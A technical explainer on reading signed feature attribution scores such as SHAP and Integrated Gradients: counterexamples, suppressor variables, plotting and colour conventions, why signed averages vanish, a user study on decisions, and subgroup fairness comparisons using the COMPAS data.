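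*Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) gives a counterexample for Integrated Gradients. The model is $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, the formula for the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel, and the reference is (0, 0).

| Resistors | Output | Shapley value of the first | Integrated Gradients score of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.19 |

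Raising the first resistor from 1 to 3 raises the output, but the resistor's Integrated Gradients score falls. The line from the reference to the case now points in a different direction, so the method averages the slope over different inputs. The score is positive before and after the change, as the sign-flip rule requires.

If the model is not monotone, a feature's Shapley value can rise while the output falls. The investor's profit, for example, is the number of shares times the change in price. Suppose the investor holds two shares and the price falls by 1, while the reference is no shares and a price rise of 3. The shares score +2 and the price change scores −4, which add up to the loss of 2. With a third share, the shares' score rises to +3, but the price change's score falls to −6 and the loss grows to 3. A reader who looks only at the shares' score would conclude that buying more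 shares helps.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted the SHAP score for age for one patient and that patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. The scores rose with age, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The scores of other features can also change with age, and a plot of the age scores doesn't show those changes.

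Such plots are accurate for additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions. In an additive model, a feature's score depends only on that feature's value, so a plot of the scores has the same shape as the model's response. The plant model is additive because it has only one feature. Its score at 20 °C doesn't show that warmer weather would lower the output, but a plot of its scores at many temperatures would show the peak at 10 °C and the decline after it.

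### Asking the model directly

To find out whether the output would rise, we can raise the feature and run the model again. The plant model's output falls from −1 at 20 °C to −1.21 at 21 °C, whichever reference we choose.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the slope at the case reliably answers the question for small enough changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that could have produced the output to a less complex set. A set is more complex the better its models can fit random noise. A slope is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope may change sign just beyond the case, but it becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are low. SHAP scores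 are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but they become informative if the trees are shallow.

A few queries can cover a larger change in the feature if we know how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01. A change of that size cannot appear and vanish within a very short stretch, so at least one of three evenly spaced queries will detect part of it. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect a change of this size over 90% of the time.

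Günther and colleagues (2026) propose explanation cards that combine queries with a SHAP plot. The software varies the age for every data point in a region around the patient and records how the prediction changes. It then draws the largest and smallest changes as two lines on the plot. If the lines are close together, the plot is a fair guide to what the model would do for similar patients. In the heart disease example they were far apart, so the doctor should not take the rising scores to mean rising risk.

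A specific recommendation may be more useful to people who want a better result from the model. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who wants a lower car insurance premium. An explanation that exaggerates the benefit of a change can lead the customer to spend more on it than they save, and nothing in SHAP's design prevents this. If the insurer instead recommends a change and states the new premium, the customer can compare the saving with the cost. Vo and colleagues prove that such a recommendation cannot leave the customer worse off if they either follow it exactly or change nothing.

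People often cannot change one feature and keep the rest fixed. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old applicant who learns that she needs another \$10,000 in her account to get a loan. If she saves \$5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the model may treat a 34-year-old differently.

### Does the feature go with higher outcomes?

Querying a model can show how it responds to a feature, but not whether the feature is related to the outcome. A feature that is unrelated to the outcome can still improve the model's predictions. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

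Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain this with an example that follows Haufe and co-authors (2014). We can think of it as two microphones. The first records a signal, either +1 or −1, plus some background noise. The second records only the noise. The noise is independent of the signal, so the second recording alone can't help predict the signal. But subtracting it from the first recording leaves exactly the signal, so the best linear model gives the first recording a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1.

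Suppose the signal is +1 in two recordings, and the noise is +2 in one and −2 in the other. The reference is the average recording, (0, 0).

| Noise | First microphone | Second microphone | Score of the first | Score of the second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 2 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 1 |

In the second recording, the microphone that carries no signal gets a positive score and the one that carries the signal gets a negative score. Both scores describe the model correctly. For example, the value of −2 from the second microphone, which carries no signal, raises the output by 2 compared with the average recording. But the positive score doesn't mean that this microphone's readings are associated with a positive signal.

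Conditional Shapley values do not solve the problem, even though they account for how features vary together. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the second microphone still scores about +0.88 in that recording. Its reading contains no information about the signal on its own, but it does once the first microphone's reading is known.

Wilming and colleagues derive the best linear model for a more general case, in which the two noise sources can have any correlation. Whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the suppressor gets a nonzero weight, and most of the methods they analyse give it some importance. One exception is a method from the 2014 paper, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the microphone example, the output equals the signal, which does not vary with the noise, so the second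 microphone gets 0.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. This requirement makes sense for a scientist who wants to learn about the signal, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the model depends on, since a fault in the second microphone would ruin the predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that a recommended change may involve a suppressor, which would change the prediction without affecting the real outcome.

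The covariance method is for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models with PatternLocal, which fits a linear model around the case and then converts the weights into a description of how the features vary with the output. On a benchmark of nonlinear tasks, PatternLocal attributed less to unrelated features than other methods did. Because its scores describe the data, a low score does not show that changing the feature would leave the model's output unchanged.

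People often treat scores as facts about the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% presented the explanations as evidence about real relationships, such as what drives customers to leave. The share was 16.1% in the leading journals.

The researchers then tested how often this reading would be right, using 81 simulated datasets with known true relationships. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether its SHAP score moved in the same direction as the true outcome. This test is more forgiving than reading the sign of a single score, since it would give the right answer for the plant on a warm day. The directions usually matched, but agreement was much poorer for some datasets, even when the model predicted well. The main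 cause was correlation between features, probably because it lets equally accurate models rely on different features.

Wang and colleagues looked for a way to detect unreliable SHAP scores when the true effects are unknown. They trained several equally accurate models on each dataset and measured how well the models' SHAP rankings agreed. Datasets with more agreement tended to have rankings closer to the true order of importance, with a correlation of 0.79. For the direction of effects, the correlation was only 0.33, so agreement between models is weak evidence that the directions are right. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses and testing them by other means.

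## How should positive and negative scores be plotted and summarised?

The same colour can mean different things in different attribution charts. In SHAP's waterfall plot, a red bar is a positive score, but in its beeswarm plot, a red dot is a case with a high value of the feature, and its score may well be negative. The table shows what the common charts usually encode.

| Display | Reference output | Score of zero | Colour |
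|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | Where the bars start | A bar with no length | Sign of the score |
| Force plot | A mark on the axis | A bar with no length | Sign of the score |
| Bar chart, one case | Not shown | The line the bars start from | Sign of the score |
| Bar chart, many cases | Not shown | The left edge (no bar is negative) | Nothing |
| Beeswarm | Not shown | A vertical line | The feature's value |
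| Violin | Not shown | A vertical line | Nothing, or the feature's value |
| Score against value | Not shown | A height of 0 | Optional, often a second feature |
| Text heatmap | In the force plot above the text | Uncoloured text | Sign and size |
| Image heatmap | Not shown | The middle of the scale, if the map is signed | Sign and size, or size only |

### Plots of one case

A waterfall plot shows completeness by placing the scores end to end, from the reference output to the model's output. For the loan applicant compared with the average applicant, it starts at the average rating of 6. Income moves the rating left to 4, and late payments then move it right to 7. Because each bar starts where the last one ended, 0 on the axis is an *output* of 0, not a score of 0. In SHAP's *waterfall plot* tutorial, the model predicts whether an adult earns more than \$50,000, and the axis is in log-odds,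 so 0 marks a probability of 50%. A positive bar can lie entirely to the left of that point.

By default the plot has at most ten rows, and the last row combines all the remaining features. If two of these features score +2 and −2, they add nothing to the row's length, so a short last row doesn't show that the features in it were unimportant.

A force plot puts the same bars on a single line. Red bars on the left show features that raise the output, blue bars on the right show features that lower it, and the two sets meet at the model's output. SHAP's documentation calls the reference output the "base value", and the plot marks it on the axis.

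A plain bar chart makes sizes easier to compare because all its bars start from the same line, but it usually leaves out the reference output. From scores of −2 and +3, a reader can then work out that the applicant is one point above the reference output, but not what that output is. The statistics package Stata draws and labels a line at the expected prediction in its SHAP plot unless the user turns it off.

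### Plots of many cases

A beeswarm plot has one row per feature and one dot per case. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* tutorial, a dot's horizontal position is its score, its colour shows the feature's value (red for high, blue for low), and dots pile up where many cases have similar scores. In the loan model's row for late payments, applicants with many would be red dots on the left and those with few would be blue dots on the right. The colours would be reversed in the row for income. If red and blue are mixed on both sides of the zero line, the feature's effect probably depends on other features, or rises and then falls.

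Violin plots replace the dots with a shape that is thicker where scores are more common. In SHAP's plain version, the whole shape is blue, and the colour has no meaning. A layered version uses colour to show the feature's value but leaves out the dots for outliers. It sometimes puts red on the outside of the shape and blue in the middle, or the reverse, but SHAP's *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* notes that this order has no meaning either.

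In a violin summary plot, the distance of a feature's scores from the zero line shows its importance. The violin's width only shows how many cases share a score, so a feature that the model barely uses would have a very wide violin at zero. SHAP's *violin summary plot* tutorial is therefore misleading when it suggests that wide violins also give some idea of a feature's importance.

Plotting a feature's scores against its values shows how the score changes with the value. In the waterfall tutorial, a capital gain of \$2,174 sharply lowers one person's output, which seems puzzling. The plot of scores against capital gains explains this by showing that small gains score lower than no gain.

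When people with the same value of a feature have different scores, the dots spread out vertically. With interventional scores, this spread means that the feature interacts with others. Colouring the dots by a second feature can show which one is involved, but the coloured plot is easy to misread. SHAP's *scatter plot* tutorial plots the scores for age and colours them by education. Among 20-year-olds, the better educated have lower age scores. The tutorial concludes that they are less likely to earn over \$50,000, but this does not follow, because the plot leaves out their education scores, which may more than make up the difference.

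The vertical axis can show each feature's effect on the model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, instead of its effect on the output. A positive score then means that the feature made the prediction worse. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) plotted both kinds of score in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, using a model that predicts deaths from health surveys. They simulated a mistake by recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms in two survey rounds. In a plot of scores for the model's output, those rounds looked skewed but kept the general shape of the training data. In a plot of loss scores for people who died, the wrong weights clearly raised the loss. The mistake was hard to see among survivors, because a higher weight made the model more confident, correctly, that they would survive.

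### Text heatmaps

A text heatmap colours each word or phrase by its score. In SHAP's *text plot* tutorial, red passages raise the model's log-odds that a film review is positive, and blue passages lower them. For one review, the reference output is −2.17 and the model's output is 3.63. The positive scores add up to about 12.15 and the negative scores to about −6.35, which together give the difference of 5.80.

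Readers can mistake a larger coloured area for a larger score. The word "But" scores +2.49. A complaint of 15 tokens (words or parts of words) covers far more of the page but scores only −0.63, about a quarter of that in magnitude.

The reference output also changes from one review to the next. When SHAP plots several reviews together, it gives them the same axis and colour range, but the first three reviews have reference outputs of −2.17, −0.72 and −2.18. The outputs probably differ because the reference is the review with its words masked, and the second review is much longer. The first masked review has a 10% chance of being positive and the second has 33%, so scores that add up to +1 would make the second review positive but leave the first one negative.

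### Image heatmaps and colour channels

Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, and each value has its own score. A heatmap has to combine the three scores, and the common ways of doing so can give very different pictures.

| Scores of the three channels | Sum | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, −5, 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| +1, +1, +1 | +3 | 3 | 3 |
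| −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 3 | 3 |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the absolute value of the sum, so the first pixel disappears. Chen and colleagues plot the sum of the absolute values, so that pixel is the brightest of the three. Neither map distinguishes the second pixel, which raises the output, from the third, which lowers it.

The signed sum is usually the best choice, because the values on the map still add up to the model's output minus the reference output. A sum of 0 is correct for the first pixel as a whole, but it hides the fact that the model may depend heavily on that pixel's colour, for example by comparing its red and green values. A map of summed absolute values would show this dependence. The caption should identify which sum was used.

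Software defaults can also remove signs. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes a mask that by default shows only the parts of an image with positive scores, so readers don't see what counted against the model's answer. The package's heatmap blurs the scores before plotting them, so neighbouring pixels with opposite signs can cancel, as colour channels do.

An image classifier also has a separate reference output for each class. SHAP's tutorial *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition* plots maps for the four most probable classes and prints the 1,000 reference outputs separately. The caption of a published map should include the reference outputs for the classes shown.

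### Rules for colour and clipping

Signed scores need a diverging colour scale, which has a pale colour in the middle and a different strong colour at each end. The pale colour should stand for zero, and the two ends should stand for values equally far from zero.

For example, the loan applicant's scores against the zero input are +10 for income and −3 for late payments. If software stretches the colour scale to fit these scores, its middle is at +3.5, so a score of +2 would get a colour from the negative side. If we fix the pale colour at zero but leave the ends at −3 and +10, the two scores look equally strong. With limits of −10 and +10, the colour for late payments is about a third as strong as the colour for income, which matches the relative sizes of the scores.

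Maps that readers will compare also need the same limits. Hentschel uses a single scale from −1.5 to 1.5 for five digits and four references, so a given shade always stands for the same score. When TruLens normalises scores, it does so separately for each item, so the same shade could stand for 10 in one image and 0.1 in another. Its heatmap also uses the rainbow scale "jet" by default, which has no pale middle, so a score of zero gets a colour as vivid as many others.

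A few extreme scores can make everything else on a map look pale, so analysts often clip the scale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* clips at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 1% of pixels the same brightness however much their scores differ. For a signed map, the positive and negative clipping points should be equally far from zero.

In a plot of scores against feature values, clipping the vertical axis can hide dots. The scatter plot tutorial shows how to clip it at the 1st and 99th percentiles. With 1,000 people, this hides about 20 dots, those with the highest and lowest scores. The caption should therefore give the clipping points.

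### Log-odds or probability?

A score has the units of the output it explains, and changing the units can change which feature looks most important. Suppose a spam filter gives a typical email log-odds of 0, or a 50% probability of being spam. One email has a known scam link, which adds 6 to the log-odds. Two other emails have a suspicious sender, which adds 2 to each. The table gives each feature's mean absolute score over the three emails.

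| Feature | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Scam link | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| Suspicious sender | 1.33 | 0.25 |

The link ranks first in log-odds, but the sender ranks first in probability. The first 2 units of log-odds raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. The next 4 units raise it by only 0.12, because a probability cannot go above 1.

If the log-odds is a linear function of the features and the reference is a single input, switching to probability keeps the order of one case's Integrated Gradients scores, because it multiplies them all by the same positive number. This number is the change in probability from the reference to the input, divided by the change in log-odds. It differs between cases, so the switch can still change the order of scores averaged over many cases.

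Chen and colleagues note that probabilities are often easier for non-technical readers. Hentschel prefers logits because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 and because each class's probability depends on the logits of all the others. Probabilities suit readers who care about the final risk, but log-odds are better for showing how the model adds up evidence. Plots should label the axis with whichever unit they use.

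Relabelling an axis does not convert the scores. SHAP's force plot has a setting that labels the axis with probabilities instead of log-odds, but the bars keep their log-odds lengths. Two bars of equal length can then represent very different changes in probability.

### Why signed averages vanish

Averaging a feature's signed scores doesn't give a useful summary over a dataset that is also the background data, because the average is exactly zero for every feature, however much the model relies on it.

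This happens because swapping the case and the reference reverses every score. For Integrated Gradients, the line between the two points is the same in both directions, so the average slope is the same. Only the difference in the feature changes sign:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(r \to x) = (x_i - r_i)\times \text{average slope} = -\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x \to r)$$

For Shapley values, take any order in which the features switch from the reference to the case. Running it backwards gives an order that leads from the case to the reference, and every step changes the output by the same amount in the opposite direction. Since the Shapley value averages over all orders, it also changes sign:

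$$\phi_i(r \to x) = -\,\phi_i(x \to r)$$

An interventional score against background data is the average of the scores against each member of that data. If we explain every member of the background data and average the results, we compare each pair of members in both directions. The two scores from each pair are opposite and cancel, and a member compared with itself scores 0, so the average is 0.

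The investor example shows this with two people, whose shares and price changes are (0, 0) and (1, −3). The output is the number of shares times the price change. The second person's score for shares is −1.5 when compared with the first, and the first person's is +1.5 when compared with the second. Comparing each person with themselves gives 0, so averaging over both people as background data gives scores of +0.75 for the first and −0.75 for the second. The mean of these two scores is 0, but the mean absolute score is 0.75.

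Hentschel reports the same pattern for the model $(x_1-1)^2 + x_2$. With expected gradients, both features have a mean score of 0.00 over a million cases, while their mean absolute scores are 1.78 and 0.80. Hentschel attributes the zeros to the symmetry of the data, but they would appear for data of any shape, by the argument from pairs.

Conditional scores also average to zero, for a different reason. Knowing some of the features raises the expected output for some cases and lowers it for others, but the average expected output over the whole population stays the same. Learning one more feature therefore changes the expected output by zero on average.

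The rule can fail if the reference is a single input. In Hentschel's example, $x_1$ has a mean score of 1.00 against the average input, because the model's average output is 2 and its output at the average input is 1. The mean can also differ from zero if the explained cases are not the background data, as when an analyst explains only one group of people.

We can use this to check a small background sample. Suppose the bank explains its predictions for all its applicants but uses a sample whose average income is 66,000, while the true average is 60,000. The mean score for income is then 2 × (6 − 6.6) = −1.2, which is how much the sample has shifted every applicant's income score.

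### What the mean absolute score hides

Positive and negative scores cancel out when averaged, so charts of overall importance usually show mean absolute scores. SHAP's *bar plot* tutorial uses these means to summarise many cases, although its bars for a single case are signed.

The mean of the absolute scores can differ from the absolute value of the mean score. Suppose the bank compares four applicants from a new branch with its average applicant. The four earn 90,000, 30,000, 70,000 and 50,000, and each has one late payment.

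| Feature | Scores | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +6, −6, +2, −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Late payments | +3, +3, +3, +3 | 3 | 3 |

Income is the more important feature by the usual measure, because it moves these applicants' ratings further. But it doesn't change their average rating. That average is 3 points higher than the reference output, entirely because of late payments. A chart that shows only one of these columns should have a label identifying which one.

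A mean absolute score also hides direction. Income and late payments could have bars of the same length even though higher income raises the rating and more late payments lower it. Splitting each bar into positive and negative parts would not show this, because the signed mean over the background data is zero and the two parts are therefore always equal. To show direction, a chart has to relate the scores to the feature's values, as a beeswarm or a plot of scores against values does.

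Averaging can also hide rare but large effects. In SHAP's income data, age has the largest mean absolute score, but capital gain has the largest single score and the largest 95th-percentile score. For text, adding up absolute scores over many reviews favours common words. The word "a" ranks highly in the text plot tutorial partly because it appears often.

Using too few references also makes mean absolute scores too large. Hentschel points out that random errors cancel when we average signed scores, but not when we average absolute scores. In the bike-rental example with 100 references, the score for the hour of day had a standard error of about 13 rentals. If the true score were 0, an error of that size would produce an absolute score of about 10 on average. Explaining more cases does not remove this bias, but using more references for each case reduces it.

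### Do the charts help people decide?

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether SHAP-style charts improve decisions. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using five datasets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four features with the largest absolute scores, with short sentences based on those scores. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

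The researchers randomly varied how the method filled in absent features, using eight versions and a control with no explanation. The table gives odds ratios for six of the versions, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, while the ratios for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
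|---|---|---|---|
| Zero input | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average case | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Cases altered to get a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made participants more confident. Participants found the zero input the least clear, and their typical decision took about 16% longer with it than with no explanation. One likely reason is that the datasets used raw numbers and coded categories as integers, so an input of all zeros often didn't describe a real person.

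The accuracy estimates are imprecise, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. For the version with the highest estimate, the standard error is compatible with odds of a correct decision anywhere from about 19% lower to 74% higher than with no explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's advice. Greater confidence without better accuracy is a reason to worry about such bias, but it does not show that participants followed the model more often when it was wrong.

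The experiment provides little evidence about which plot to use, because everyone who saw an explanation saw the same kind of bar chart. The chart showed only four of as many as 54 features, so participants could not check that the scores added up to the change in output.

The quality of the scores may matter more than the researchers suggest in their summary. They trained neural networks to approximate the scores quickly. For most versions, the network's top feature matched that of a slower, more accurate calculation 80–90% of the time. The match rate was only 63% for conditional scores and 53% for the version with altered cases, the two versions that raised confidence the most.

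## How are scores compared between subgroups?

When a model gives one group of people higher outputs than another, signed scores can show which features account for the gap. Suppose the bank in the loan example has equal numbers of city and rural applicants. City applicants average 70,000 in income and 2.5 late payments, while rural applicants average 50,000 and 1.5. The average applicant overall is the same as before, with a rating of 6.

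| | City | Rural | City minus rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for income | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Mean score for late payments | −1.5 | +1.5 | −3 |
| Mean rating | 6.5 | 5.5 | +1 |

City applicants' higher incomes raise their mean rating by 4 points relative to rural applicants, and their extra late payments lower it by 3. These differences add up to the one-point gap between the two groups' mean ratings.

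### Why the differences add up

By completeness, each applicant's rating is the reference output plus that applicant's scores, so a group's mean rating is the reference output plus the group's mean scores. If both groups have the same reference, the reference output cancels when we subtract one group's mean rating from the other's:

$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_i \big(\bar\phi_{i,A} - \bar\phi_{i,B}\big)$$

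Here $\bar f_A$ is group A's mean output and $\bar\phi_{i,A}$ is its mean score for feature $i$.

In a linear model, each difference in mean score is the feature's weight times the gap between the groups' mean values. For income, this is 2 × (7 − 5) = 4. A city applicant and a rural applicant with the same record get the same scores, so this difference does not mean that the bank treats the groups differently. It arises because the groups have different incomes and the model uses income.

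SHAP can plot these differences as one bar per feature. Swapping the groups reverses every sign, so the axis label should give the order of subtraction.

### A simulated lender

The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, related to a 2020 workshop paper by Scott Lundberg, applies this method to simulated borrowers. The simulation has 10,000 people, about half of them women, and four features: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Sex has no effect on the true risk of default. Boosted decision trees predict the log-odds of default, and the tutorial subtracts men's mean output from women's. When the data contain no errors, the difference is close to zero.

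The tutorial then adds errors to the data. In one version, women's reported incomes are about 15,000 too low on average. The model now predicts a higher risk for women than for men, and the bar for reported income accounts for the gap.

An error in the recorded outcomes is harder to trace. When the records omit some of the women's defaults, the mean outputs for men and women stay about the same, because the model cannot learn the error from four features unrelated to sex. The tutorial then adds a feature related to sex, a purchase score for "brand X". The model uses it to predict a lower risk for women, and the gap appears in the purchase-score bar, although the purchase scores are accurate.

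Another version combines the missing defaults with a second error, which records women's job histories as too short. The first error lowers women's predicted risk and the second raises it, so the total shows no measurable gap. The separate bars show the two errors pointing in opposite directions. The errors cancel only on average, so a woman who has never bought brand X still gets a worse rating than she should because of her job history.

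Finally, the tutorial adds sex to the model as a feature. The whole gap that was attributed to the purchase score is now attributed to sex, and the job-history bar stays the same. The tutorial concludes that the purchase-score gap came from errors in the default records. This is correct only because the simulation made true defaults independent of sex. If women really did default less often, the bar for sex could look the same.

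SHAP gives a similar warning about income. The plot cannot show whether women's incomes are under-reported or actually lower, because both would produce the same bar. A lender could correct a reporting error but would have to decide how to treat a real difference.

The simulation is also an easy case because each tree uses only one feature, so the features cannot interact. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that dividing a gap among features ignores causal links between them. For example, if short job histories lead to low incomes, part of the income bar is due to job history. The overview describes a method, FACTS, that instead divides the gap among causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the outcome.

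### What the charts show and hide

The table compares common ways to plot two groups' scores.

| Display | Spread and overlap | Group size | Uncertainty of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaid histograms | Shown | Shown if the heights are counts | Not shown |
| Split violins | Shown | Usually not shown | Not shown |
| One beeswarm per group | Shown, but overlap is hard to judge | Roughly, from the number of dots | Not shown |
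| Bars for the difference in means | Not shown | Not shown | Shown if the bars have error bars |
| Bars for each group's mean absolute score | Not shown | Not shown | Shown if the bars have error bars |

Overlaid histograms show one feature at a time. If their heights are counts, a small group may be barely visible beside a large one. Scaling both to the same area fixes this but hides the difference in group size. A split violin draws one group's distribution on the left half and the other's on the right, so a chart can fit many features. However, its smooth outline can make a group of 25 people look as well measured as a group of 25,000. If each group has its own beeswarm, the plots need the same horizontal scale.

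A bar showing the difference in means can make two groups look more distinct than they are. Suppose incomes within each of the bank's groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30,000. The income bar is +4, but a randomly chosen rural applicant would have a higher income score than a randomly chosen city applicant about 32% of the time.

In *Dispersion vs Disparity*, Holder and Xiong (2022) tested how hiding this spread affects readers. They showed crowdworkers charts of social outcomes for different groups. Bar charts and dot plots, which hide the variation within groups, tended to increase stereotyping, meaning that readers were more inclined to explain a gap by the group's own strengths or failings than by external causes. Plots that show individuals or prediction intervals reduced this tendency. The charts did not show attribution scores, but a bar for a difference in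 mean scores hides variation within groups too.

The difference between two group means also doesn't show the means themselves. A bar of +4 could come from means of +2 and −2 or from +5 and +1. SHAP can instead draw each group's mean absolute scores side by side, but this removes the signs. If every city applicant scored +2 for income and every rural applicant scored −2, the two bars would have the same length.

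Uncertainty depends mainly on the smaller group. If the bank compares 1,000 city applicants with 25 rural ones, the income scores have a standard deviation of 6 within each group, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{1000} + \frac{6^2}{25}} \approx 1.2$$

The 95% confidence interval for the income bar therefore runs from about 1.6 to 6.4, and adding more city applicants would hardly narrow it. Individual scores in a minority group may also be less reliable. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that such groups often lie in regions with little data, where the explanation may depend on extrapolation.

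### Race in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is secret, and race is not one of its inputs. Researchers have often studied its ratings of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to find out whether it is biased against Black people.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, analysed 5,278 Black and White defendants from this dataset. They counted a rating in the top six of COMPAS's ten risk levels as a prediction of 1 and a lower rating as 0.

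Their method, cohort Shapley, uses only these predictions and does not run the model. It starts with the mean prediction for everyone in the data. As each of a defendant's features becomes known, it keeps only the people who match the defendant on all the known features and takes the mean prediction for this cohort. Each feature's score is its Shapley value, calculated from these means.

For example, suppose the mean prediction is 0.50 overall, 0.58 for Black defendants, 0.30 for defendants with no prior convictions, and 0.34 for Black defendants with no prior convictions. For somebody in the last group, learning race first raises the mean prediction by 0.08, and learning race second raises it by 0.04. If these are the only two features, the score for race is the average of the two increases, +0.06.

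Like other conditional methods, cohort Shapley can credit a feature that the model does not use. Mase and colleagues want this property because a model can discriminate through features associated with race. But the cohorts shrink as features are added, and with many features, the cohort that matches the defendant on all of them often contains only the defendant. This study used five features with at most 120 combinations of values, so that cohort still contains about 44 people on average.

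Race had a positive score for every Black defendant and a negative score for every White defendant. The effect was larger among men.

| | Mean score for race |
|---|---|
| Black men | +0.072 |
| Black women | +0.045 |
| White men | −0.112 |
| White women | −0.065 |

The opposite signs of the group means are expected, because these scores average to zero over the whole dataset. The histograms show the stronger result that all scores within each group had the same sign. When Mase and colleagues explained false positives (people predicted to reoffend who did not), the histograms overlapped, and a few people in each group had scores of the opposite sign to the rest.

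Mase and colleagues also used recorded reoffending as the output. The mean race scores of Black and White defendants differed by 0.080 for reoffending, compared with 0.168 for the prediction. Knowing a defendant's race therefore changes the expected prediction about twice as much as it changes the expected outcome. They draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, because a variable missing from the data could change the size or even the sign of some effects.

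The violins in one of their charts are easy to misread. They show group means from 1,000 random reweightings of the data, so their width represents uncertainty about the mean. In most violin plots of scores, the width represents variation between people, so the caption has to state which one is shown.

### Distances between groups of scores

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) studied the same dataset with ordinary SHAP scores. The researchers could not run COMPAS either, so they trained boosted trees to imitate its ratings, with race as an input. The trees' output was a *low* risk rating, so a positive score favored the defendant. Being White tended to raise the output and being Black tended to lower it.

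To compare whole distributions, they used the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. For two groups of equal size, we can sort each group's scores, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on, and average the gaps:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big|a_{(k)} - b_{(k)}\big|$$

where $a_{(k)}$ and $b_{(k)}$ are the $k$-th lowest scores in the two groups. If one group's scores are −3 and +3 and the other's are −1 and +1, both means are 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 2.

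Two random samples almost never match exactly, so the distance is usually above zero even if race has no effect. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after shuffling the race labels.

| | Actual race | Shuffled race |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score for race | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Distance between groups, people who did not reoffend | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| Distance between groups, people who reoffended | 0.110 | 0.010 |

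Race clearly matters more to the imitation than a random label does. But this doesn't show that COMPAS itself uses race, because the imitation may use race as a substitute for information that COMPAS has and the public data lack.

The Wasserstein distances probably add little information beyond the means here. If the two groups' scores lie mostly on opposite sides of zero and have an average size of 0.05, their means differ by about 0.10, which is close to the reported distances. The Wasserstein distance also has no sign, so it cannot show which group benefits.

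Jain and colleagues treat a mean absolute score near zero for race as a sign of demographic parity, meaning that the outputs have the same distribution in every group. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) shows that this sign can fail when features are dependent. Suppose a model returns its only input, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. One group has the values −1 and 1, and the other has −2 and 2. Group membership scores 0 under both the interventional and the conditional method, even though the second group's outputs are twice as far from zero. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that scores for a protected attribute can also be small because SHAP may share the credit with correlated features such as ZIP code.

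### Comparing all the features together

Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call equal treatment. It requires the scores for all the features, taken together, to have the same distribution in each group. This guarantees demographic parity, because each output is the reference output plus the sum of its scores.

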